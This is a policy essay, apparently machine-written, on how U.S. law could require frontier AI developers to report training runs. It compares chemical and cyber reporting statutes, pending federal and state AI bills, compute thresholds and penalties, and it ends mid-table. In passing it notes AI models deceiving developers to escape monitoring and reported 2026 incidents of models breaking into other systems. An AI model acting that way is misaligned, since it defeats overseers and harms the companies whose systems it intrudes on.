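The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards illustrate the risk of accepting a sunset clause in exchange for votes. The program required facilities to report to the Department of Homeland Security if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decided which facilities were high-risk, approved their security plans and inspected them.

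Congress had extended the program four times with bipartisan support, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409-1 to extend it for another two years. One member called the measure a "date-change bill" and hoped the committee would improve the program after the bill passed (Congressional Record, 2023). But Senator Rand Paul blocked quick consideration in the Senate on July 26, and senators left for the summer. The program's authority expired on July 28 (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023).

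The regulations remained in print, but CISA could no longer enforce them. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*, the agency stopped inspecting facilities and no longer required them to report chemicals or follow their security plans. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) indicates that checks of workers against terrorist watchlists stopped too. Four months later, Kelly Murray, who ran chemical security at CISA, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that for the first time in 15 years the country had no regulatory program of this kind.

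The program had clear authority, quantity thresholds, experienced inspectors and almost no opposition in the House, but these didn't help when it needed a vote in a busy week and one senator objected.

### A mandate without a rule

CISA's authority under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is secure, but companies don't have to report anything under the law until CISA's rule takes effect. They will then have 72 hours to report a serious cyberattack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

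Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that CISA planned public meetings for March 2026 but had to cancel them when its parent department's funding lapsed. CISA held the meetings in June and sent a final rule to the White House on October 1. The rule was still under review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

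CISA had problems besides funding. Its proposal would have covered more than 300,000 organizations, and many commenters wanted a narrower rule that matched other federal reporting requirements. The agency was also short-staffed, and in September it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies while finalizing the rule (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). A training-run rule for 15 companies should be far easier to write, but Congress would still be wise to put the basic duty in the statute so that it doesn't depend on an agency meeting its deadline.

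CIRCIA's enforcement design is worth copying. If a company reports on time, the law protects its report from public disclosure and limits how regulators and plaintiffs can use it. If CISA has to issue a subpoena, it may pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators. This gives companies a reason to report on time, even though the law sets no fine for missing the deadline.

CIRCIA may eventually apply to some AI developers, since CISA's proposal covered large companies in the information technology sector. Those developers could then have to report a hack in which model weights were stolen, but they would not have to report an ordinary training run.

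### Why some duties last

| Law | Inspection | Penalty for not reporting | Secrecy | Does the authority expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act | EPA visits and subpoenas | Civil: $37,500 a day before inflation; criminal: up to $50,000 a day and one year in prison | Covers justified trade-secret claims, but generally not health and safety studies | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act | International inspectors, with consent or a warrant | Civil: up to $5,000 per violation; up to one year in prison if knowing | Business secrets exempt from FOIA; up to five years in prison for officials who leak | No |
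| Foreign-investment survey law | No site inspections | Civil fines; up to $10,000 and one year in prison if willful | Statistical and analytical use only | No |
| Chemical-facility program | CISA site visits | Up to $25,000 a day | A protected category for security information | Yes, in July 2023 |
| CIRCIA | None, but CISA can issue subpoenas | Contempt of court for defying a subpoena | Exempt from FOIA, with limits on use | No |

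The three long-running laws have permanent authority and state explicitly what companies must report. They also exempt most small businesses through thresholds and protect at least some business secrets. Large penalties seem to matter less, since a company that fails to file a chemical-weapons declaration may owe only $5,000. But three laws are a small sample, and all of them cover industries that were already used to federal paperwork.

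Reporting requirements need permanent staff because reports are only useful if someone reads them. EPA, for example, has completed reviews late because it couldn't keep up with notices that require a decision. A training-run notice that required no decision would need fewer staff, but they would have to know enough about AI to recognize an incomplete answer.

### Pounds, megawatts and operations

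A threshold in pounds remains useful over time because 25,000 pounds of a solvent are as toxic today as they were when EPA wrote its rule. But the same amount of training compute can produce a more capable model each year as methods improve, so a fixed compute threshold would gradually miss more dangerous models. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, bringing more ordinary developers over the threshold.

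Timing reports is also harder for training runs than for chemical plants. A chemical plant takes years to build and may run for decades, so EPA can learn a good deal from reports every four years. A cluster at BIS's threshold can finish a reportable run in 29 days. Ninety days' notice would take about three times as long as the run, so developers would probably fight it. Five days' notice, which the chemical-weapons treaty requires for extra production, would cause much less delay but give officials little time to respond.

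Chemical laws also tend to treat research leniently. EPA's *Determining if You Are a Manufacturer or Importer Required to Report* deals separately with small quantities made for research and development. These are generally exempt because a few grams in a laboratory rarely endanger the public. But an AI model kept for research can be its developer's most capable one. A research exemption copied from chemical law would exempt the models that voluntary testing already tends to miss.

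Inspectors can measure a tank of phosgene and compare it with the plant's purchases and sales. Electricity use is easier to check because the utility has its own meter. A meter at an AI data center shows that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering customers. To find out, officials would need the developer's logs or a cloud provider's records of which customer used which chips. An inventory check would also miss the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place.

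Publishing only totals, as EIA plans to do for 1,400 data centers, would also protect a handful of AI developers much less well.

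## Bills that would require frontier developers to report

Congress could settle most of the argument over section 705 by giving AI developers an explicit reporting duty, as it did for chemical companies and foreign-owned businesses. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI as of December 4, 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, which is much more than BIS asked for in 2024. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not require a developer to report a training run to the government before starting it.

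### Two earlier attempts

Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024, three months after BIS proposed quarterly reporting. The bill would have created a review office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier developers, and it also covered large data centers and cloud providers. It expired a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

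In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would create a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit information to the program and could not deploy a model until they complied, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the program's safety criteria would cover the training data and the model weights themselves. BIS had sought information only on who held the weights and how companies protected them.

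A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Most reporting laws set a maximum penalty instead of a minimum. A ban on deployment would still give the government little leverage over a developer that never planned to deploy. The text introduced in the U.S. Senate also calls for a plan for permanent oversight that includes proposals for licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware.

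### What California and New York already require

States acted first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators moved away from liability and toward transparency after the fight over an earlier California bill, SB 1047. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.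 The state attorney general enforces the law (TechBriefly, *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025) and can seek up to $1 million per violation. California's public-records law does not apply to the incident reports or the summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for a repeat violation. Large developers will also have to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, and describes all three states' laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

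California and New York don't require training plans from developers or anything from the owners of large clusters. The California developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in summer 2027 would not have to tell either state before starting.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members from each party in releasing a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would write CAISI into law, direct it to make voluntary standards, and block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. ArcaMax reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year would have to publish safety frameworks.

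The draft copied much of the state laws, but FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes some differences. A company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual injury or damage, but it left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring.

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the oversight part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The bill dropped the revenue test for the lowest tier and added deception to the list of incidents. It kept the rule that an incident need not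 hurt anyone, so a developer would have to report the theft of model weights even if the thief had not yet used them.

### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tier below it.

| Tier | Size | Main duties |
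|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | A public report on each new model by the time of release; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Yearly registration; a published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; a summary every three months of catastrophic risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | An assessment by a licensed private verifier at least every six months |

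These requirements would all apply starting at 10^26 operations. The bill counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward that total, but not test-time compute. BIS had left open whether to include later training in the count.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the threshold every two years but could only raise it. That conflicts with the bill's instruction to set a threshold that includes the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower the number. The bill also mistakenly refers to "subsection (l) of section 2" for the compute threshold, though the definitions in section 2 have numbers, not letters. The drafters presumably meant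 the twelfth definition, and a court would probably read it that way.

Under the size test, a laboratory that has raised $3 billion, spent all of it on AI and sold nothing is not a "large" developer, because it fails the revenue half of the test. It would have to publish a report only if it released a model. Until then, it would only have to report incidents. Voluntary testing is likely to miss such a laboratory too.

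### What the government would learn about a training run

Under the July bill, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current registration, which is the closest the bill comes to requiring notice before training. On the registration form, the company would have to list its names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about its models or computers. Sections 4 and 5, which contain the bill's reporting duties, impose none on cloud providers or cluster owners.

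If the bill were fully in force in 2027, and the California developer had earned $800 million and spent $3 billion on AI over the previous three years, it would count as a large developer and would already have registered. It would not have to file anything on April 15, when BIS's rule would have required a notice of the summer run. The run would take about 87 days on a cluster at BIS's threshold, using 40 percent of capacity. If the developer's staff then used the model internally, the next quarterly summary would have to cover any catastrophic risks from that use, and the government might first learn of the model from that summary.

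On November 1 the developer gives the model to trusted partners under a confidentiality agreement. The bill would let the developer postpone the public report as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary by November 1. That is 200 days after BIS would have received the developer's notice.

If hackers stole the weights in September, after training had finished, the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A theft early in the run might not have to be reported, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and this run would not pass that number until its 29th day.

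A regulation could fill part of the gap. Very large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a report after each assessment, with any "additional information" that the Under Secretary requires by regulation. The Under Secretary could try to use that phrase to ask about planned runs and training compute. Developers would argue that the additional information must concern the assessment, and a judge would decide. The provision would not cover the California developer, which is too small.

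### Penalties and secrecy in the July bill

The maximum civil penalty for breaking the reporting rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that sent a quarterly summary 90 days late could owe up to $90 million. Fines under section 705 are much smaller. A large developer would be fined $10,000 a day for developing a model without a current registration, or $3.65 million a year, which is a small amount for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

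Section 5 exempts the private verifiers' assessments from FOIA. Section 4, which covers incident reports and quarterly summaries, tells the Under Secretary to limit access to officials who need the information but has no such exemption. To withhold those documents from the public, the government would have to rely on Exemption 4, and a summary of how a model might cause a disaster is not obviously "commercial" information. Even the exemption in section 5 cites FOIA as a whole rather than Exemption 3, so a journalist could argue that it doesn't meet the test Congress set in 2009. A court would probably uphold it anyway, since the provision has no other plausible meaning.

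State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports and could sue to enforce the duties. FOIA doesn't bind states, so unless Congress said otherwise, each state's own records law would determine whether the public could obtain the state's copy.

### Private verifiers

The July bill relies heavily on independent verification organizations, which are private firms that the Under Secretary would license to assess the largest developers. These firms would see the developers' unredacted records and systems, including those for models in internal use. A firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

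Supporters like this design because the government struggles to keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, said in an endorsement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would work better than fixed rules.

The bill would limit verifiers' accountability. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a disaster involving a model it had assessed, except in cases of death or serious injury where the plaintiff shows willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license. Developers would also choose and pay their own verifiers, though the Under Secretary would have to write rules against conflicts of interest.

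The verifiers' reports and the quarterly summaries may also be harder to defend in court than a purely factual training notice. A developer could compare a summary of "catastrophic risks" to the climate-risk predictions in the Ninth Circuit's November ruling. The government would answer that it was asking only for a summary of an assessment the company had already made. Cato has said it will probably look more closely at what the June draft means for free expression.

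### Approval before release and government testers

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, it still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, making it the least prescriptive of the three bills now under discussion.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organizations would do the verification. They think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called in September for independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only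 legislation could make every company accept them.

Developers applying for a license would have to tell the regulator a lot about each model they wanted to release, but officials would need a separate reporting requirement to learn about training runs and models for internal use.

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. The act is unrelated to AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill about AI models used by the federal government.

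The sponsors' outline would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Officials would therefore know about powerful models that never reach the market, which voluntary testing can miss entirely.

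One provision of the SAFE AI Act would probably require training reports in effect. Hashim and colleagues quote the provision, which would let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". The most obvious input is training compute. To enforce a limit on it, CAISI would need to know how much each company planned to use and how much it had used. For a company that rents its chips, the cloud provider's records would be the natural way to check its usage.

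The draft's main weakness is its long delay. The Secretary of Commerce could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, a cluster at BIS's threshold could finish 18 reportable runs, one after another. Until reporting began, the Secretary would have to rely on information that companies volunteered to decide when to use the emergency power.

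Neither the outline nor Transformer's comparison gives a compute threshold for the SAFE AI Act, and the comparison gives none for MONITOR. A lawyer assessing how either bill affects training runs should first check when a model becomes "covered". If a model is covered only once training is complete, the bill has the same gap as the July FRONTIER Act.

### One national standard or a federal floor

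*Preemption*, in which a federal law displaces state law, has been the most bitterly disputed part of these bills. Sponsors' positions on it changed greatly between June and December 2026.

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that people's protection should not depend on their zip code and that developers should not have to navigate dozens of legal regimes. The first point is a good reason to pass a federal law, but not to block stronger state laws. The second is more persuasive as a forecast than as a description of the present, because three states have frontier laws and they are similar enough that one safety framework could satisfy much of what they require.

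The June draft would not have preempted generally applicable state laws or laws about models already on the market, such as rules for companion chatbots. But it could have preempted all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

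The July bill would preempt less state law. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which supports the bill, says it would override state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Those three subjects are most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover.

A federal law that replaced the state laws could leave a period with no reports. Under the July bill, a large developer would have a year after enactment to publish its safety framework, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If preemption took effect at enactment, California would stop receiving reports months before the federal government started. The gap could also last longer than these deadlines suggest, since CISA's cyberattack rule is more than a year late.

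SB 53 already provides a milder way to avoid duplicate reports. It allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal incident-reporting law that is at least as strict, and a developer can then comply with the state's incident rule by following the federal one. The July bill might well meet that standard on timing, because its 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days.

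On September 14, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two days later, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed.

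None of the three pending bills would preempt stronger state laws, in line with the coalition's view. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The lack of preemption also hurts supporters of reporting, because companies that want relief from state laws now have less reason to back a federal law.

### Where the bills stand

| Bill | Sponsors and status | What a developer must do | Effect on state law |
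|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan and four others; discussion draft, June 2026 | Publish safety frameworks | Blocks state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Obernolte, with five cosponsors; introduced July 23, 2026 | Register, report incidents and internal risks, undergo audits | Overrides state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures |
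| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Undergo private verification, without binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff; introduced December 3, 2026 | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; discussion draft, December 2, 2026 | Report incidents, meet government standards and accept government testing before any use | Keeps stronger state laws |

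None of these bills is likely to become law before this Congress ends in January, when the ones already introduced will expire. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Of the three current proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican.

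Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help all three bills. The bills will still need the President's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. In June, Axios described the White House as skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

Other members have narrower or less finished plans. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and build their successors. CAISI could do this more easily if it knew what companies were training.

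Anthropic has also proposed a bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* criticizes it in the headline for applying only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. The FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures to define catastrophic risk. Both figures describe harm a model might cause, so a developer's duties could begin before a disaster. But a developer planning its next run cannot yet measure what the finished model could do.

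## Drafting a reporting statute that lasts

A law that requires advance notice of a training run has to rely on facts the developer already knows, such as how much computing power it has booked. A statute that required only this notice could be a few pages long, but it would still need most of the clauses of a longer law, because a gap in almost any of them could stop the reports.

### Purpose and findings

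BIS had to present its 2024 questions about AI safety as questions about military supply because it was relying on the DPA. Congress can avoid that problem by naming both national security and public safety as purposes of the statute. A bill that named only national security might win more votes, but developers could object to questions about a model that deceives its users.

The purpose clause should also rule out licensing. Bullock and colleagues concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation, and that Presidents generally should not create one without Congress. If a reporting law left the point open, officials might later claim that Congress had authorized such a system. The clause could read:

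> The purpose of this Act is to inform the government of large training runs and computing clusters in time for it to assess risks to national security and public safety. Nothing in this Act requires anyone to obtain approval before training a model.

Congress should base its findings on documented events, such as the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' systems. A judge weighing a First Amendment challenge will want to know why the government needs the information, and past events are better evidence of that need than predictions.

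### The responsible agency

BIS already runs compulsory surveys and handles confidential business data. But it also controls exports, and since June 2026 developers have had reason to worry that it might use their reports for other purposes. Commerce's model-testing center, now called CAISSI, has more AI expertise but a small budget and no permanent director. A new office would avoid both problems but could take years to staff.

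The best choice for now is probably to have BIS receive the reports and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, write the rules for counting compute. Whichever agency Congress picks, the duty to report should begin on a fixed date, even if the agency has not finished its rules. Otherwise reporting could be delayed for years, as cyberattack reporting has been.

### Who has to report

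The main reporting duty belongs with developers because they know their own plans. The definition of "developer" has to cover companies that divide one project among themselves. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes treating formal partners as a single developer for this reason.

> "Developer" means a person that trains a model or has one trained on its behalf, together with its affiliates and any partner that has agreed to help train the same model.

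Partners could choose one company to file for all of them, with every partner liable if nobody filed.

Requiring cloud providers to report as well would let officials check what developers report. Providers bill by the hour and often cannot see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, so their reporting threshold should be based on chip-hours. A reasonable threshold is 35 million H100-hours in 90 days. That is about 16,000 chips running continuously, enough for 5 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent use. The statute should express this as 1.25 × 10^26 operations at the chips' maximum speed, because the H100 will go out of use. A much lower threshold would cover many ordinary businesses and invite a Fourth Amendment challenge.

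Cluster owners should register large installations once and update the entry when capacity changes. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers may learn to train dangerous models across several clusters, each too small to attract monitoring. Its suggested responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and lowering the size threshold, though it accepts that a lower threshold would make tracking more intrusive. If a law only requires reports, it may be enough to make each owner add up the capacity of all the sites it can use to train one model, however far apart.

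### The trigger

A fixed compute threshold is easy to apply, but it dates quickly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass that threshold in the coming months. The European Commission can change the threshold, and experts and EU governments had urged it to, but it had not committed to doing so. A statute that gives an agency the power to adjust a threshold therefore also needs to set a deadline for using that power.

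It is not obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) also gives reasons to raise it: society adapts to capabilities that were once dangerous, and regulators can assess only a limited number of models. The paper recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year, and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

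A statute could also set a threshold that adjusts itself, for example to one tenth of the largest known training run. One extreme run could distort such a formula. If a single company trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a competitor's run of 3 × 10^26 would no longer be reportable. Tying the threshold to the trend across several leading models would reduce this problem.

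A statute could instead define covered models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI write a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities. That could work for duties that begin after testing, but not for a notice due before training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) adds that a trigger based on dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them.

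#### What a compute number misses

Reinforcement learning is the easiest omission to fix, because the statute can count the compute used in every stage of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite 2025 estimates that training after the initial run already took 10 to 20 percent of the total.

Distillation is harder to cover, because the training compute for a "student" model trained on a large "teacher" model's answers may fall well below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing models this way can cut training compute up to about tenfold.

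A developer can also spend more compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace about 99 percent of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that many of these techniques stop helping after a point. It suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained further to benefit from long computation. At $2 per H100-hour, however, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million, so that threshold would cover startups and universities.

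*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include test-time compute. But a developer's total test-time compute depends heavily on how many customers it has. A mediocre chatbot with 100 million users could consume more than a much more capable model that only its developer uses. It makes more sense to require covered companies to report their test-time compute than to use it to decide which companies are covered.

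#### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these difficulties by regulating large developers. Their sample trigger covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plan to spend that much in the current one. Such a law would cover a large company's small and distilled models too, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already have ways to treat companies under common control as one.

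A spending trigger alone would still miss some large runs. A project of 3 × 10^26 operations needs about 210 million H100-hours, or $420 million at $2 an hour. A developer that spent less than $580 million on its other research could complete that project and stay below a $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss combining spending and compute triggers. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because developers can substitute one for the other, for example by paying people to write training data instead of using more compute.

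A combined trigger could read:

> A developer must report if it (1) plans or conducts a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or (2) spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year. The Secretary must review the threshold in (1) each year and may change it by rule, to between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, so that it covers the runs likely to produce the most capable models. The Secretary must consider training efficiency, past reports and the number of runs covered.

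After *Loper Bright*, a judge would ask what limits Congress had placed on the Secretary's discretion. Those limits are the range, the stated goal and the listed factors. A company covered only because of its spending could file a yearly statement of its largest runs, its distilled models and its test-time compute.

### What counts as training compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they generate 100 private samples of synthetic data and train on the best 10, they count the compute used to generate all 100. They can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and the original training of a teacher model.

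Casper and colleagues would count teacher models and abandoned branches of a project, because leaving them out understates the cost of developing a capable model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure excluded the teacher model that had helped train it. However, adding a teacher's compute to every student's total would count the same operations many times. A reporting law can avoid this by having the developer identify the teacher and report only the student's own compute. It would require this notice for any student trained with more than 10^25 operations if its teacher was above the main threshold.

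Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done purely for safety, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training can also improve capabilities, and the two are hard to separate. The advice from Erben and colleagues suits a reporting law better, because a developer whose safety work pushed it over the threshold would only have to file a report.

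Fine-tuning by another company needs its own rule. The European Commission treats the second company as responsible for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and its *General FAQ* explains that the company only has to document its own changes. Pistillo and Villalobos prefer 15 percent, based on evidence that fine-tuning measurably improves performance at about that level. The lower threshold suits a statute that requires only a simple notice, while the higher one makes more sense if crossing it brings expensive duties.

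Finally, the statute has to allow for honest errors. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. Erben and colleagues want developers to make two estimates, one from the chips used and one from the size of the model and its data, and take their geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together). The two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Estimates of 1.2 × 10^26 and 0.86 × 10^26 give 1.02 × 10^26, just enough to require a report. Erben and colleagues would also excuse developers from tracking in detail minor operations that make up less than 20 percent of the total. The statute should still count those operations, because otherwise a run of 1.2 × 10^26 could fall just under the threshold.

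### What to report and when

A notice before training should contain only facts: the developer's name, the planned compute and how the developer estimated it, the number and type of chips, the sites and cloud providers, the planned dates, and a security contact. After training, the developer should add the final compute, who holds the model weights, and the results of any tests it has run. An itemized account of the compute, as Casper and colleagues propose, would let officials see what the developer left out of the total and why.

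A yearly total for test-time compute would be enough, and officials should not ask for customers' queries. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring individual queries threatens users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

Quarterly deadlines are convenient for officials but miss short runs, and a long waiting period would make the notice feel like a license. It is better to start the clock when the developer commits the computing power. Erben and colleagues suggest a first notice at that point, typically three to four weeks before training, with more information once training ends and again when the model is final. The EU allows two weeks from when the developer knows that a model will pass the threshold. An American version could be slightly stricter:

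> A developer must file a notice within 7 days after committing computing capacity to a covered run, and before the run begins. It must file a second report within 14 days after the run ends. These duties begin 180 days after enactment, whether or not the Secretary has issued rules.

### Verification

Officials can compare a developer's notice with its cloud providers' reports, and look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Whistleblower protection matters most at companies that train in their own data centers, because officials have no cloud provider's report to compare with the company's figures. Officials should also be able to inspect records, with a warrant if the company objects.

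The agency may not have enough experts to check compute reports. The federally funded research centers that the Federation of American Scientists suggested for AI evaluations could do this too. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

### Penalties and a split training run

A penalty for not reporting deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of discovery, exceeds what the company gains by not reporting. Suppose the statute is in force in 2028 and allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day a notice is late. A developer plans to train a model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations, using two cloud providers at once. Provider A will supply 60,000 H100s and perform 1.6 × 10^26 of the operations, and Provider B will supply 34,000 H100s and perform the other 0.9 × 10^26. At 40 percent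 utilization, the run takes about 78 days.

The developer signs the contracts on May 1 and starts training on June 1. In October it decides to fine-tune the model with another 0.5 × 10^26 operations on 20,000 of its own chips, which brings the project's total to 3 × 10^26. The additional training equals 20 percent of the original run, so a 15 percent rule requires a new notice. Providers report within 14 days after a customer passes 35 million chip-hours.

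| Due date | Who reports | What they report | Project total on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2028 | Developer | Planned run and both providers; receives a project number | 2.5 × 10^26 |
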